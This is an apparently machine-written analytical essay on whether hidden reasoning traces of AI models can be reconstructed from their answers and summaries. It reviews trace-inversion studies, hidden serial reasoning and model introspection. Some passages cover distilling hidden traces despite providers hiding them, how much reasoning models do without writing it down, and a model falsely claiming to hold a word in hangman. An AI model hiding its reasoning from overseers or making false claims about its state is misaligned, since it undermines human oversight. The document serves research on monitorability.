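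Low anchoring is a sensible goal for training data, because the student won't have the answer when it faces a new question. A reconstruction, however, should show some anchoring. A real trace leads to its answer, so knowing the answer should make the trace somewhat easier to predict. If the model's predictions were exactly right, knowing the answer would reduce uncertainty over a whole trace by an average of I(T; Y | X), the information that the answer carries about the trace. A reconstruction with less anchoring than the real traces would use too little of the evidence.

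A skeleton also adds no evidence about the hidden run. On the vector problem, it might contain the steps "set up the ratios", "check the signs" and "backtrack". The backtracking would make the trace less like a justification written afterwards, but the model would have invented it, just as it would have invented a smooth derivation.

Shen and colleagues ask for the most realism in their reconstruction prompt. They tell the model to use the reference answer "privately" and to write a first-person monologue that sounds like someone working out the problem in real time "on a first encounter", with no hint that the answer was available. One of their published reconstructions opens with "Okay, let's see" and never mentions a reference answer. In their ethics statement, they call such traces plausible and warn against reading them as verbatim accounts of a model's internal reasoning.

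The instruction to write as if encountering the problem for the first time removes a clue that the text is a reconstruction. It can also make the reconstruction less accurate. Researchers compared hidden traces from Claude Opus 4.8 with their summaries, and half of those traces gave the answer before deriving it. A monologue written as a first encounter would have concealed that.

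## Tests of whether reconstructions match the original reasoning

Checking a reconstruction requires the real trace, so Zhang and colleagues tested their method, Trace Inversion, on DeepSeek-R1, an open model whose traces anyone can read. They withheld R1's traces from the reconstruction model, then compared its reconstructions with the real traces.

### Reconstructing DeepSeek-R1's traces

In the more realistic version of the test, the reconstruction model was trained on R1-Distill, a weaker surrogate for R1, and learned to write its traces from its questions, answers and summaries. R1-Distill solves 32.6% of the problems in JEEBench, which come from an Indian engineering entrance exam, while R1 solves 87.1%. The reconstruction model then wrote a trace for each of R1's answers, with or without R1's summary as input.

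R1 doesn't come with official summaries, so a language model wrote them. It was told to imitate GPT-5 mini's summaries in three to six short sections totaling roughly 600 to 900 tokens. It was also told to include moves such as "a pivot after a failed attempt" and to skip purely mechanical arithmetic. These summaries may preserve discarded attempts better than commercial ones do, but they probably omit most arithmetic slips.

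Zhang and colleagues describe the overlap between reconstructed and real traces as high. Token overlap measures how far two texts consist of the same tokens, on a scale up to 100. With the weak surrogate, it was 52.76 when the reconstruction model had summaries and 49.01 when it didn't. By this measure, a summary several hundred tokens long adds less than four points to what the question and the answer already provide. (The paper's text and its table of overlap scores disagree on one of the upper-bound figures, though this doesn't affect the comparison.)

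The small difference could mean that the summaries contain little about the particular run, that the reconstruction model uses them poorly, or that the measure is too crude to detect the improvement. The measure is certainly crude. In the vector problem, "the first component is 10, not −8" and "the first component is −8, not 10" consist of the same tokens, so a measure that ignores order would give them a perfect score. Two correct accounts of the same step could score much lower if they were worded differently.

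One of the published examples shows how hard it is to interpret a resemblance. The question is how many terms remain after expanding and combining

(x + y + z)²⁰²⁶ + (x − y − z)²⁰²⁶.

A term xᵃyᵇzᶜ survives when b + c is even, which gives 1014² = 1,028,196 terms. R1's real trace and the reconstruction both open with "Okay, so I have this problem here", derive this condition, and discuss a mistake about terms in which b and c are both odd. R1 tried the exponent 2 and noticed that yz survives, contrary to the intuition that b and c must each be even. The reconstruction instead uses the exponent 3 and describes an initial count of three terms rather than four, which missed xyz.

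The summary mentions no mistake, so the reconstruction model seems to have correctly predicted that R1 would make one with odd exponents, then made up the details. The prediction isn't very surprising, since odd exponents are the obvious place to make a mistake in this problem, and a second run of R1 might well have contained a similar passage.

### Comparing with a fresh run

An overlap of 52.76 is hard to judge without knowing how closely R1's traces resemble each other, because any two traces on the same question will share its numbers, its technical terms and usually its answer, along with common words and habits of phrasing. The weak surrogate also had an advantage. DeepSeek made R1-Distill by training a smaller model on R1's output, so a reconstruction model that learns R1-Distill's style indirectly learns R1's.

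The necessary control is to run R1 again on the same question, keep a fresh trace that reaches the same answer, and compare it with the original. If fresh traces had an average overlap of 60 with the originals, rerunning the model would produce a closer match than reconstructing the trace does, even though the new run has no access to the original trace. The reconstructions would be more impressive if the average were 40. Zhang and colleagues do not report this comparison in the main text or in the appendices, which contain benchmark scores, prompts and examples.

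Researchers in other areas do use a baseline of this kind. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) measured how similar language models' research hypotheses were when proposed for the same paper. On one collection of papers, similarity averaged 0.72 between two samples from a single model and 0.64 between samples from different companies' models. Someone who saw only the 0.64 might take it as evidence of a special connection between the models. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tested how well one comment could be used to find other comments on the same item. Comments from another run of the same model scored 0.92 to 0.95 out of 1, and comments from other models scored 0.74 to 0.84, partly because every model used the same topic words for a given item.

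For reasoning traces, the baseline could be high. *Accelerated Test-Time Scaling with Model-Free Speculative Sampling* (2025) took two traces per problem from a 7-billion-parameter version of R1-Distill on competition mathematics and found that over 90% of pairs of adjacent tokens occurred more than once. That count includes repetition within a single trace, so it can't be compared with 52.76, but it suggests that unrelated runs overlap a lot.

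Even if a reconstruction matches the original run better than a fresh run does, it may contain no information about the original. In the earlier example where 30% of compatible traces contain a slip, a writer who always leaves slips out agrees with the original 70% of the time and a fresh run agrees 58% of the time, though neither has any information about the original. Reconstructions that stick to what is typical could have the same advantage on token overlap.

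A further comparison deals with this. Let t be the original trace, t′ a fresh trace with the same answer, r the reconstruction of t, and sim any measure of similarity. The quantity of interest is the average of

sim(r, t) − sim(r, t′).

If a reconstruction is closer to its own trace than to other traces for the same question, the writer had some information about that particular run. The writer who always omits slips scores 70% against both the original trace and the others, so the difference between the scores is zero. The difference must also be zero on average if the two runs have identical answers and summaries. When only the final value matches, any difference comes from the summary or the worked solution.

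The same idea gives a simple test that makes no assumptions about the scale of the similarity measure. A researcher could put the real trace among 19 newly sampled traces with the same answer and see which is closest to the reconstruction. If the reconstruction were based only on the question and the answer, the real trace would be closest one time in 20.

Test results also depend on the similarity measure. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) compared traces that models wrote in different languages, with separate scores for overall similarity, the steps and their order. Overall similarity could stay high even when the steps and their order diverged, and this also happened between pairs of English traces. A high overall score would therefore be weak evidence that a reconstruction had the right steps, even with a proper baseline.

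### What student models learn from reconstructions

Zhang and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether reconstructions are useful for training. They trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on various kinds of material and tested them. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and on JEEBench, when R1 supplied the answers.

| Training material | Qwen, MATH500 | Llama, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, JEEBench |
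|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1's answers only | 61.0 | 44.0 | 21.6 | 17.2 |
| Weak surrogate's own traces | 63.2 | 48.8 | 19.7 | 11.3 |
| Reconstructions, weak surrogate, no summary | 66.4 | 44.8 | 29.7 | 16.3 |
| Reconstructions, weak surrogate, with summary | 71.8 | 50.2 | 36.3 | 24.2 |
| Reconstructions, R1 as surrogate, no summary | 74.1 | 62.0 | 33.2 | 25.2 |
| Reconstructions, R1 as surrogate, with summary | 74.4 | 59.2 | 37.1 | 26.1 |
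| R1's real traces | 72.2 | 59.6 | 43.7 | 23.8 |

Training on reconstructions worked clearly better than training on bare answers on most of these tests, but not on a third test, of programming, where almost every kind of training material made the Llama model worse. With the weak surrogate, summaries also added 5 to 8 points to the scores in the table. This gain was larger than the one in token overlap, though the two scales aren't comparable.

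The claim that reconstructions can be better than real traces has much weaker support. Reconstructions score higher in seven of the paper's 24 comparisons, including those on the programming test, and by at most 2.4 points. A score near 72% on a 500-problem test has a standard error of about two points from sampling alone. Six of the seven come from the condition in which R1 was its own surrogate, so the reconstruction model had trained on R1's real traces. The seventh is the Llama model's score of 24.2 on JEEBench, where the paper gives the score for real traces as 23.8 in the table and 23.1 in the text.

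Zhang and colleagues attribute these cases to the lack of dead ends in the reconstructions. They regard the abandoned approaches that R1's traces often include as noise for a student model, while a writer who knows the answer can go straight to it. Their example is a proof that x² + y² < 1 for positive x and y with x³ + y³ = x − y. R1 considered Jensen's inequality, tried the substitution x = y + k, and gave up on both. The reconstruction sets t = y/x and reduces the claim to t(2t² − t + 1) > 0, which is true for every positive t.

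If this explanation is right, the reconstructions teach better because they misrepresent what R1 did. A direct test would be to remove the dead ends from R1's real traces and train on the result, but Zhang and colleagues don't report one. There is also evidence against the explanation. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) trained a version of R1-Distill to imitate the predictions it made when it could see the solution. The model's responses became shorter and contained fewer expressions of uncertainty, and its scores fell sharply before partly recovering. Lee and colleagues' student model also did worse when trained on traces whose writer had seen the answer. Whether hesitation and failed attempts are noise probably depends on the student model and the task.

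A student model's test score can't replace a comparison with the real trace, because inaccurate traces can be useful for training and accurate ones can be much less useful. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on artificial school mathematics problems with deliberately damaged traces. When each training trace belonged to a different problem, the resulting model wrote traces for the wrong problem every time but still answered 82% of familiar kinds of problems correctly. When 30% of the sentences were out of order, the model solved 75% of problems that took 15 operations, compared with 25% for a model with no trace. In *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025), small changes to the wording made real traces much less useful for training but preserved their information.

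For GPT-5.4 mini, the only evidence is test scores. Training the Qwen model on reconstructions of GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning, with R1 as the surrogate, raised its MATH500 score from 68.4% (training on answers only) to 76.0%, and its JEEBench score from 27.6% to 43.7%. But training on R1's own traces, which contain no information about GPT-5.4 mini, gave 72.2% and 43.7%. For the Llama model, R1's traces gave better scores than the reconstructions on both tests. R1 is about as capable as GPT-5.4 mini, so much of what the student models learned may have been R1's way of reasoning. With the weak surrogate, the reconstructions beat the surrogate's own traces in three of the four comparisons, so GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries must have contributed something, though not necessarily information about its hidden steps.

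Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether these reconstructions match GPT-5.4 mini's real traces, but argue that this "does not matter in practice" if the student models improve. That is fair for their purpose, which was to show that hiding traces doesn't protect a model from imitation. But it doesn't support reading the reconstructions as a record of GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning, because they include doubts and checks, like the "Wait" in the vector problem, that nobody has observed in that reasoning.

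### Explanations of pupils' mistakes

Explanations reconstructed from a wrong answer allow a different check, which is whether they lead to that particular mistake. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 to explain wrong answers to school mathematics problems, writing as a confident seventh-grader who makes one plausible mistake and arrives at the given answer. The model wrote up to 12 explanations for each answer, 26,584 in total.

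Another model, acting as an experienced teacher, rated how realistic each explanation was from 1 to 5. In a separate check, Ikram and colleagues removed the final answer from the explanation and had a small model continue from there. They had trained the small model to follow flawed reasoning, because stronger models tend to repair it. Even after seeing examples of the task, Claude Opus 4.6 returned to the correct answer 70.7% of the time.

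The teacher model gave 67.3% of the explanations the top rating, but only 42.9% led the small model to the intended mistake. Part of the gap comes from the small model, which recovered the wrong answer from just 70.2% of the explanations already in the dataset. An explanation could also fail because the removed line contained the essential step. But even against a ceiling of about 70%, many explanations that looked realistic didn't lead to the intended mistake.

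Some explanations failed because the writer knew the required answer. In one problem, Julia buys a package of spoons, receives 5 more, uses 3 and has 12 left. The explanation correctly finds that her package held 10, then subtracts 6 to reach the required 4, although the problem contains no 6. Ikram and colleagues call this "correct-then-fudge" and told the teacher model to give such explanations the lowest rating. The filter isn't perfect, because one of their published examples of a good explanation works out the correct speed of 90 miles per hour and then replaces it with 60 for a poor reason.

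Several explanations can pass both checks, so passing them doesn't show what a pupil did. One question asks how many bracelets Caitlin can make from 264 large and 264 small beads if each bracelet takes 12 large and 24 small. The right answer is 11, and the wrong answer to explain is 22. A pupil could get 22 by dividing the 264 large beads by 12 and ignoring the small ones, by dividing all 528 beads by 24, or by finding 11 and doubling it. Ikram and colleagues kept five explanations of this answer, and at least two for 52.6% of the questions for which they kept any. A teacher given only one explanation would have no warning that others fit equally well.

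The pupils in the dataset are simulated too, so the explanations can't be compared with a real child's reasoning. Ikram and colleagues warn against treating the explanations as a diagnosis.

### TraceForge and RECAST

Later systems for reconstructing the reasoning of commercial models were mostly built to produce useful traces. *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) trained a generator to write traces in the style of Qwen, the student model's family. A critic model learned to distinguish real Qwen traces from generated ones, and the generator then learned to write traces that the critic would classify as real.

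An independent judge, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-SOL, estimated how likely each trace was to be real. Real Qwen traces received an average of 0.66 and generated ones 0.68. When the critic picked the best of four generated traces, the average rose to 0.82. The score measures how much a text looks like a Qwen trace to the judge, so it doesn't show whether the text matches the reasoning from a particular run.

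Wang also trained one student model on 5,000 answers from Claude Fable 5 with the accompanying thinking text, and another on the same answers with generated traces. The model trained on generated traces finished 3.7 and 7.1 points higher on two programming tests. The 3.7-point lead is a difference of six problems out of 164. Each condition had one training run, and the model trained on Claude's text was unstable, scoring 66% on the 164-problem test at one checkpoint, 34% at a later one and 65% at the end. The paper also advertises a service that supplies such traces, so an independent replication would be useful.

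Wang describes the accompanying text in this comparison as Fable 5's real reasoning, but according to Anthropic's documentation, any thinking text its API returns is a summary. If the text came through the API, one student model learned from summaries and the other from full-length traces, and the result would be much less surprising.

The Qwen conversations raised no such doubt, because both the real and the generated traces were available for the same answers. Comparing them would have tested the accuracy of the generated traces, but the paper reports no direct comparison. Its stated goal is a useful training trace "rather than a verbatim reconstruction of the teacher's hidden reasoning".

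Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RECAST*, reconstruct traces from the question and the answer alone. They describe the results as "auditable", meaning that each trace has clear stages, makes sense by itself, doesn't mention that it is a reconstruction, and doesn't give away the answer early. They say that this is weaker than faithfulness, and that exact recovery is "neither required nor claimed". Their one documented test run used a single mathematics problem to check that the parts of the software worked together. They also report successful reconstructions for GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3, but they count a reconstruction as successful if it passes the system's own checks of format and content.

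Some of the detail comes from the system's instructions, which require the writer to explain which approaches it considered, why it abandoned one, and how it verified the key steps. If the trace is shorter than a minimum based on the length of the answer, the system sends it back with a request for more derivations, alternatives and checks. An abandoned approach may therefore appear in the trace because the first draft was too short. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the risk of padding.

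Other reconstruction prompts leave little room for failed attempts. Shen and colleagues ask for a clear, step-by-step line of reasoning, and Ikram and colleagues forbid backtracking and even the word "wait". The number of discarded attempts in a reconstruction therefore depends partly on the prompt, and the same answer could produce many under one prompt and none under another.

### Scoring attempts, errors and deciding steps separately

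A better test would use an open model with visible traces, and questions that it solves in several ways, sometimes making and correcting errors. Researchers would run the model about 20 times on each question and have a summarizer condense every trace. A reconstruction model would then write a trace for each run under three conditions: with the answer alone, with the answer and the run's own summary, and with the answer and the summary of another run that reached the same answer. The last condition is needed because any competent summary may help the reconstruction model solve the problem, which would improve the reconstruction without conveying anything about the specific run. The reconstruction model should come from a different model family than the tested model, so that its traces don't match the originals just because the two models share a style.

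Annotators who don't know which texts are real would list three things in each trace.

- *Discarded attempts.* They record the method and roughly where the model gave it up. *ReJump* (2025) offers a possible aid, since it represents a trace as a tree of steps and a series of jumps between them, and scores the similarity of each separately. Two traces could contain the same methods but abandon them in a different order.
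- *Errors.* They record the quantity that was wrong, the wrong value and any correction. A reconstruction with a sign error in a when the real error was in b would not count as a match. It would count in a looser tally of whether there was any sign error, which researchers should report separately.
- *Deciding steps.* Researchers label these in the real traces by resampling. Readers of a reconstruction then choose the step that they think decided the answer. Another group makes the same choice from the real trace. If they do no better, the problem lies in reading influence from text, and a more accurate reconstruction wouldn't solve it.

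For discarded attempts and errors, the researchers should report omissions and inventions separately, as with summaries. Otherwise, a writer who left out every discarded attempt and error could score well on simple agreement.

Each score also needs both controls: the fresh run and the comparison with other runs' traces. The invented results below, for the vector problem, show how to read the scores alongside these controls.

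| Feature | Reconstruction agrees with its own trace | Reconstruction agrees with other runs' traces | Fresh run agrees with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Whether there was a repaired slip | 70% | 70% | 58% |
| Deciding step | 40% | 35% | 33% |

The reconstructions in this example recover the strategy from the visible output. They are also right about slips more often than a fresh run is, but no more often for their own run than for any other, so they contain no information about whether a slip occurred in their own run. The result for deciding steps is ambiguous because, with 400 independent traces, each of these percentages would have a standard error of about 2.4 points, and a five-point difference could easily be chance. Averaging the three rows would give 67% agreement with the reconstruction's own trace and 52% with the others. Nearly all of that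 difference comes from the strategy, so the averages would wrongly suggest a general success.

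## What can be recovered, at what level of detail, and from what evidence

A reconstruction can have the right strategy even if the mistakes in it are invented. If all the compatible traces share a feature, the real trace must have it too, just as the number of apples in the shopper's $10 purchase must be even. How much the compatible traces share depends on the task, the level of detail at which they are described, and what other evidence is available.

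### Levels of description

A level of description is a rule for deciding which traces count as the same. The table applies four levels to the vector problem, for a reader who has a worked answer that uses ratios.

| Level | Traces in a group share | What the worked answer shows about the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Exact words | Every token | Almost nothing |
| Sequence of steps | The same operations on the same quantities, in the same order | An order that works, but perhaps not the one the model followed |
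| Strategy | The method that produced the answer | The method presented, which the trace probably used too |
| Intermediate results | The same calculated values, in any order | Values such as 10 and −4, which the trace probably contains |

Grouping traces makes recovery easier because a group's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its traces. Suppose 10⁹⁰ equally likely traces are compatible with the visible output, and 95% of them use ratios. A guess at the exact words would almost certainly be wrong, but a guess that the trace used ratios would have a 95% chance of being right.

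The levels don't form a simple scale from fine to coarse. Runs A and B both use ratios, but one calculates 10 where the other calculates −8. The ratio and cross-product strategies differ, but both include the values 10 and −4.

The worked answer shows that the model had the correct b by the time it wrote the solution, which rules out an uncorrected misreading like the one in run B. At least three kinds of trace are still possible. The model may have used ratios from the start. It may have found −1/3 by comparing coefficients and then checked it with ratios. Or it may have begun with the cross product, dropped a minus sign and started over with ratios. All three could lead to the same written solution, because a written solution follows the order that is easiest to read.

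*Structure-Mapping-Guided Self-Explanation for Learning Mathematical Procedures* (2026), which models how learners make sense of worked examples, uses a stricter standard for steps. An explanation must use the intended operations and take each number from the right place in the example. In the vector problem, the expression 1 − 3·(−3) contains two 3s, one from the coefficient in a − 3b and one from b. An explanation that mixed them up would still get 10.

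Some experiments suggest that the coarser levels preserve most of what a model needs to finish a problem. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), removing every letter from mathematical traces reduced a model's accuracy at extracting the answer by only 1.3 percentage points. With the prose removed and the lines shuffled, accuracy was still 83%. The models in *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* could delete each attempt once they had written down its outcome, which reduced memory use by 85% and performance by 8.67%. However, an investigator may need the deleted attempts.

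A level of detail can also be too coarse to be useful. For example, a reader learns little from knowing that every compatible trace "reasons about vectors". Readers should choose the level based on the question they want answered, before looking at a reconstruction.

### Tasks that force intermediate steps

Some tasks almost require a model to work through intermediate steps. One is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. A model can solve it by writing the parity so far after each digit. For 1011, this gives odd, odd, even, odd.

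The reason is the design of transformers, the networks behind nearly all large language models. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can do many calculations at once, but its results go only to later layers. To build on a result from the last layer, the model has to write a token and read it back. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that without written steps, the number of layers limits how many calculations can depend on one another in sequence. Writing T intermediate tokens raises that limit to about T.

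*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the exact results. Without written steps, and with numerical precision that grows slowly with the input, transformers can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems solvable by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size whose gates include a majority vote. They remain limited to this class if the number of written steps grows only logarithmically with the input. With polynomially many steps, an idealised transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Most of this theory depends on the unproven conjecture that this larger class contains problems outside TC⁰.

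Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, avoid the conjecture by simplifying the network so that each attention head attends to only one position. They prove that a trace for parity must grow at least in proportion to the input's length. If the trace were much shorter, one could fix some digits so that the others no longer affected the answer. That is impossible for parity, because changing any digit changes the answer. They prove similar lower bounds on trace length for multiplication, finding a median and deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. By contrast, deciding whether every digit is 1 needs no trace, because a single attention head can detect a 0.

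Some evidence suggests that the pattern holds in practice. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) compared how three older open models performed on five tests with and without written steps. Writing steps tended to help more on tests that the researchers had classified as more serial, with a correlation of 0.66.

The theorems show that a model's answers can reveal something about its traces. If a model reliably solves long parity problems, its traces must contain intermediate work, even if the summaries mention none. But the theorems don't establish what that work is. A model could keep a running count of the 1s instead of a running parity. When Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 500 digits, the models still succeeded with traces that contained only about every third running parity.

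Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found a similar choice of methods inside the network. Their models had to work out the order of a set of objects after a series of rearrangements. They identified two methods that the models used, and found no evidence of the obvious alternative, which is to update the order after each rearrangement. In one, the model combines neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, the pairs into fours and so on, so it can find the order after eight rearrangements without using the order after the fifth. In the other, it first uses parity to rule out some of the possible orders. The method a model learned varied a great deal between training runs.

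The theorems also concern methods that work on every input as the inputs get longer, so they imply little about a single answer. For example, a guess at parity is right half the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 seems to have remembered some of its AIME answers before deriving them. The vector problem is so small that no theorem implies that a capable model must write anything to solve it.

Models can also do some serial reasoning without writing it down. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model would naturally work out the year first, but it may have seen her name beside "United States" often enough to skip that step. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested models on questions with two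 or three such steps and allowed no written reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro, now an older model, correctly answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones when the prompt included filler that counted from 1 to 300. Without the filler, the figures were 46% and 18%.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, limit such hidden work by calculating the longest chain of elementary operations, such as additions, that a model can need between one readable token and the next. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the chain is at most 11,662 operations long. Because a single layer uses hundreds of these operations, the limit is lower than it may seem.

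How much serial reasoning a model can do without writing it down depends on the network's design. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) found that a refined measure of this depth mostly follows the number of layers in open models and has grown slowly. It also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If so, Astra still has to write down long serial reasoning in some form, though the text may be hard to read. Designs that feed activations back into the network in place of words could remove that need, but even they may skip steps. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) found that on longer tasks, one such model concentrated on the late intermediate results.

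The steps a task requires are also the least informative about a particular run, because anyone can work them out from the question, as with the running parities. No task requires a model to drop a minus sign, or to try the cross product and give up. Such errors and discarded attempts are additional to the minimum that the theorems set.

### Evidence from outside the summary

The argument from underdetermination assumes that the writer has only the question, the answer and the summary. In practice, the writer may have much more evidence, especially when the model works as an agent that runs programs and edits files.

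Suppose the model has a calculator while it works on the vector problem, and the log shows that it evaluated (k − 3)(−4) − (2k + 2)(10), which is the cross product. Even if the worked answer uses ratios, the reader knows that the model also tried the cross product, and may be able to tell from the time of the call which came first. A history of file changes can be just as useful in programming. If an agent rewrote a function, ran the tests, saw them fail and restored the old version five minutes later, the history contains the discarded attempt itself.

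Such records are particularly valuable because they don't depend on the summarizer or on anyone's expectations about how models reason. A reconstruction that conflicts with a reliable log is wrong, however natural it sounds. But a log covers only what the model did with its tools. It won't show an approach that the model considered and rejected in its trace, or why the agent restored the old function.

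Token counts are weaker evidence. A count is high only relative to the model's usual trace length for similar problems, which varies with context. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) gave models the same mathematics problems in different contexts and found that the number of reasoning tokens differed significantly. When the prompt included long irrelevant material, Qwen3-32B briefly dismissed it and showed no sign of confusion. An investigator could easily misinterpret a difference in length between a run from the middle of a long conversation and reruns in a new conversation.

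### Habits and single runs

Running a model again shows what it tends to do. Suppose an open model tries the cross product first in 60 of 200 runs on the vector problem, all with the same visible output. The estimated rate is 30%, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. With 20,000 runs, the standard error falls to about 0.3 points, but the chance that the model tried the cross product first in the original run is still about 30%.

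Reruns can show with confidence what happened in a single run only if nearly all of them do the same thing. If all 20,000 reruns calculate 10 at some point, the original run almost certainly did too, provided that the reruns reproduce its conditions. This is the same kind of knowledge as in parity problems, but it comes from observation rather than a theorem.

Customers of a hosted model can't see the traces of reruns, so they can learn about fewer of the model's habits. They can still measure how often it gives a certain wrong answer, or how its answer changes with the wording of the question. For many purposes that is what they need. For example, a company deciding whether to keep using a system should care more that an error occurs in 5% of runs than whether it occurred in a particular run.

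### Asking the model what it did

One way to try to recover a hidden reasoning trace is to ask the model how it reached its answer. If the trace is still in the model's input, the model can draw on it, and an accurate reply would leak or summarize it. This is harder once the trace is gone, because the model can no longer refer to it.

In that case, the model must reconstruct the trace as any other writer would, even though it produced the trace itself. Its activations from the earlier run no longer exist, and the run did not change its weights, so its reply can draw only on the visible output and its general knowledge.

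*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues that any explanation a model gives for an answer comes from a separate, later computation, which isn't guaranteed to use whatever led to the answer. The model may produce a plausible explanation from the answer alone.

In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026), GPT-5.1 hosts a game, claims to be thinking of a five-letter word and tells the player that the word contains no A. When asked to be honest, it replies that it has no word and that its claim was "role-play, not an actual stored state". That is probably true, but the reply is also newly generated text. If a hidden trace had named a word and then disappeared, the model could not have drawn on it for the reply.

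The model might still have an advantage over other writers if it knows its own habits better than they do. The evidence on this is mixed, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). It describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations did so better than a second model trained on the first one's behaviour. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) also reports an advantage for models that explain their own internal mechanisms. By contrast, *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) had models judge whether text was generated at a high or low temperature, the setting that controls how random their choices are. The models did no better than chance on their own text, and no better than other models did.

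Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found simpler explanations for some of the positive results. In one kind of study, models predict labels that researchers derived from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues showed that basic classifiers could predict these labels at least as well from the input alone. They accept that Binder's result may show a real advantage, but note that the model could gain it by simulating what it would do. Such a simulation would help a reconstruction in the same way as rerunning the model, by revealing the model's habits rather than what happened in one run.

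None of these experiments removed a trace and then asked the model to report it. A direct test would use several runs of an open model that produced the same visible output. Researchers would delete each trace, ask both the original model and a different one what it contained, and compare each report with the trace from its own run and with the traces from the other runs. The original model might be more accurate overall, but if the traces were gone, neither model's reports should match the trace from the correct run better than the others, except by chance.

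Fluent self-criticism is not a sign of accuracy. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six frontier models guess authors' ages, then told them the real ages and asked them to explain their reasoning. A model blamed the text or the setup in only 4 of 603 sessions. The model that described the bias most fluently was also the most affected by it.

### Training, explanation and investigation

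For training data, it hardly matters whether a reconstruction describes the original run. *Stepwise-Querying* (Yu, Wang and Wang, 2026) gets a brief solution from a teacher model, then asks the teacher to derive each step afresh and correct any mistakes, without trying to recover the original run. Student models trained on this data scored best in 14 of 16 comparisons with three other methods.

One example is the equation √((x − 1)²) = 2, for which the teacher's first answer might be x = 3. If asked to justify that answer, the teacher may correctly check that x = 3 works, whereas a fresh derivation should also find x = −1. The corrected solution is better training material, but it no longer contains the mistake, so it can't show why the teacher missed x = −1.

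A user who wants an explanation may need only a sound argument for the answer. With k = −1/3, the vector ka + b is (−10/3, 4/3), which is −1/3 times (10, −4), so the vectors are parallel. This calculation fully justifies the answer even if the model found k in some other way. A reconstruction can also serve as an explanation if the reader can check its steps and the provider labels it as an argument written afterwards.

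If a model rejects someone's loan application, the applicant may want to know whether their postcode influenced the decision. They can't learn this from a sound argument for rejection, because they are asking what caused the decision. That question requires experiments on the model, such as changing the postcode and running it again, and even those show only how the model treats such applications in general.

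Investigating an incident is the most demanding use, because the investigator needs to know what happened in one run. The best evidence is the original trace, if the provider still has it, though even this can omit an important influence. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, neither the trace nor the answer contained an acknowledgment of the hint in 11.8% of the cases in which it influenced the model. Without the trace, the investigator can use reconstructions, preferably several that disagree, for ideas about what to look for.

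Suppose the investigator suspects that the model misread b in a run that ended in k = −1/3. A reconstruction that includes the misreading is no evidence that it happened, and testing the model on perpendicular vectors would show only whether it tends to misread b. A calculator call from the original run that evaluates 1 − 3·3 would be much better evidence, because it would show that the sign was missing in that run. But it wouldn't show whether the model misread b from the start or dropped the sign while entering the calculation.
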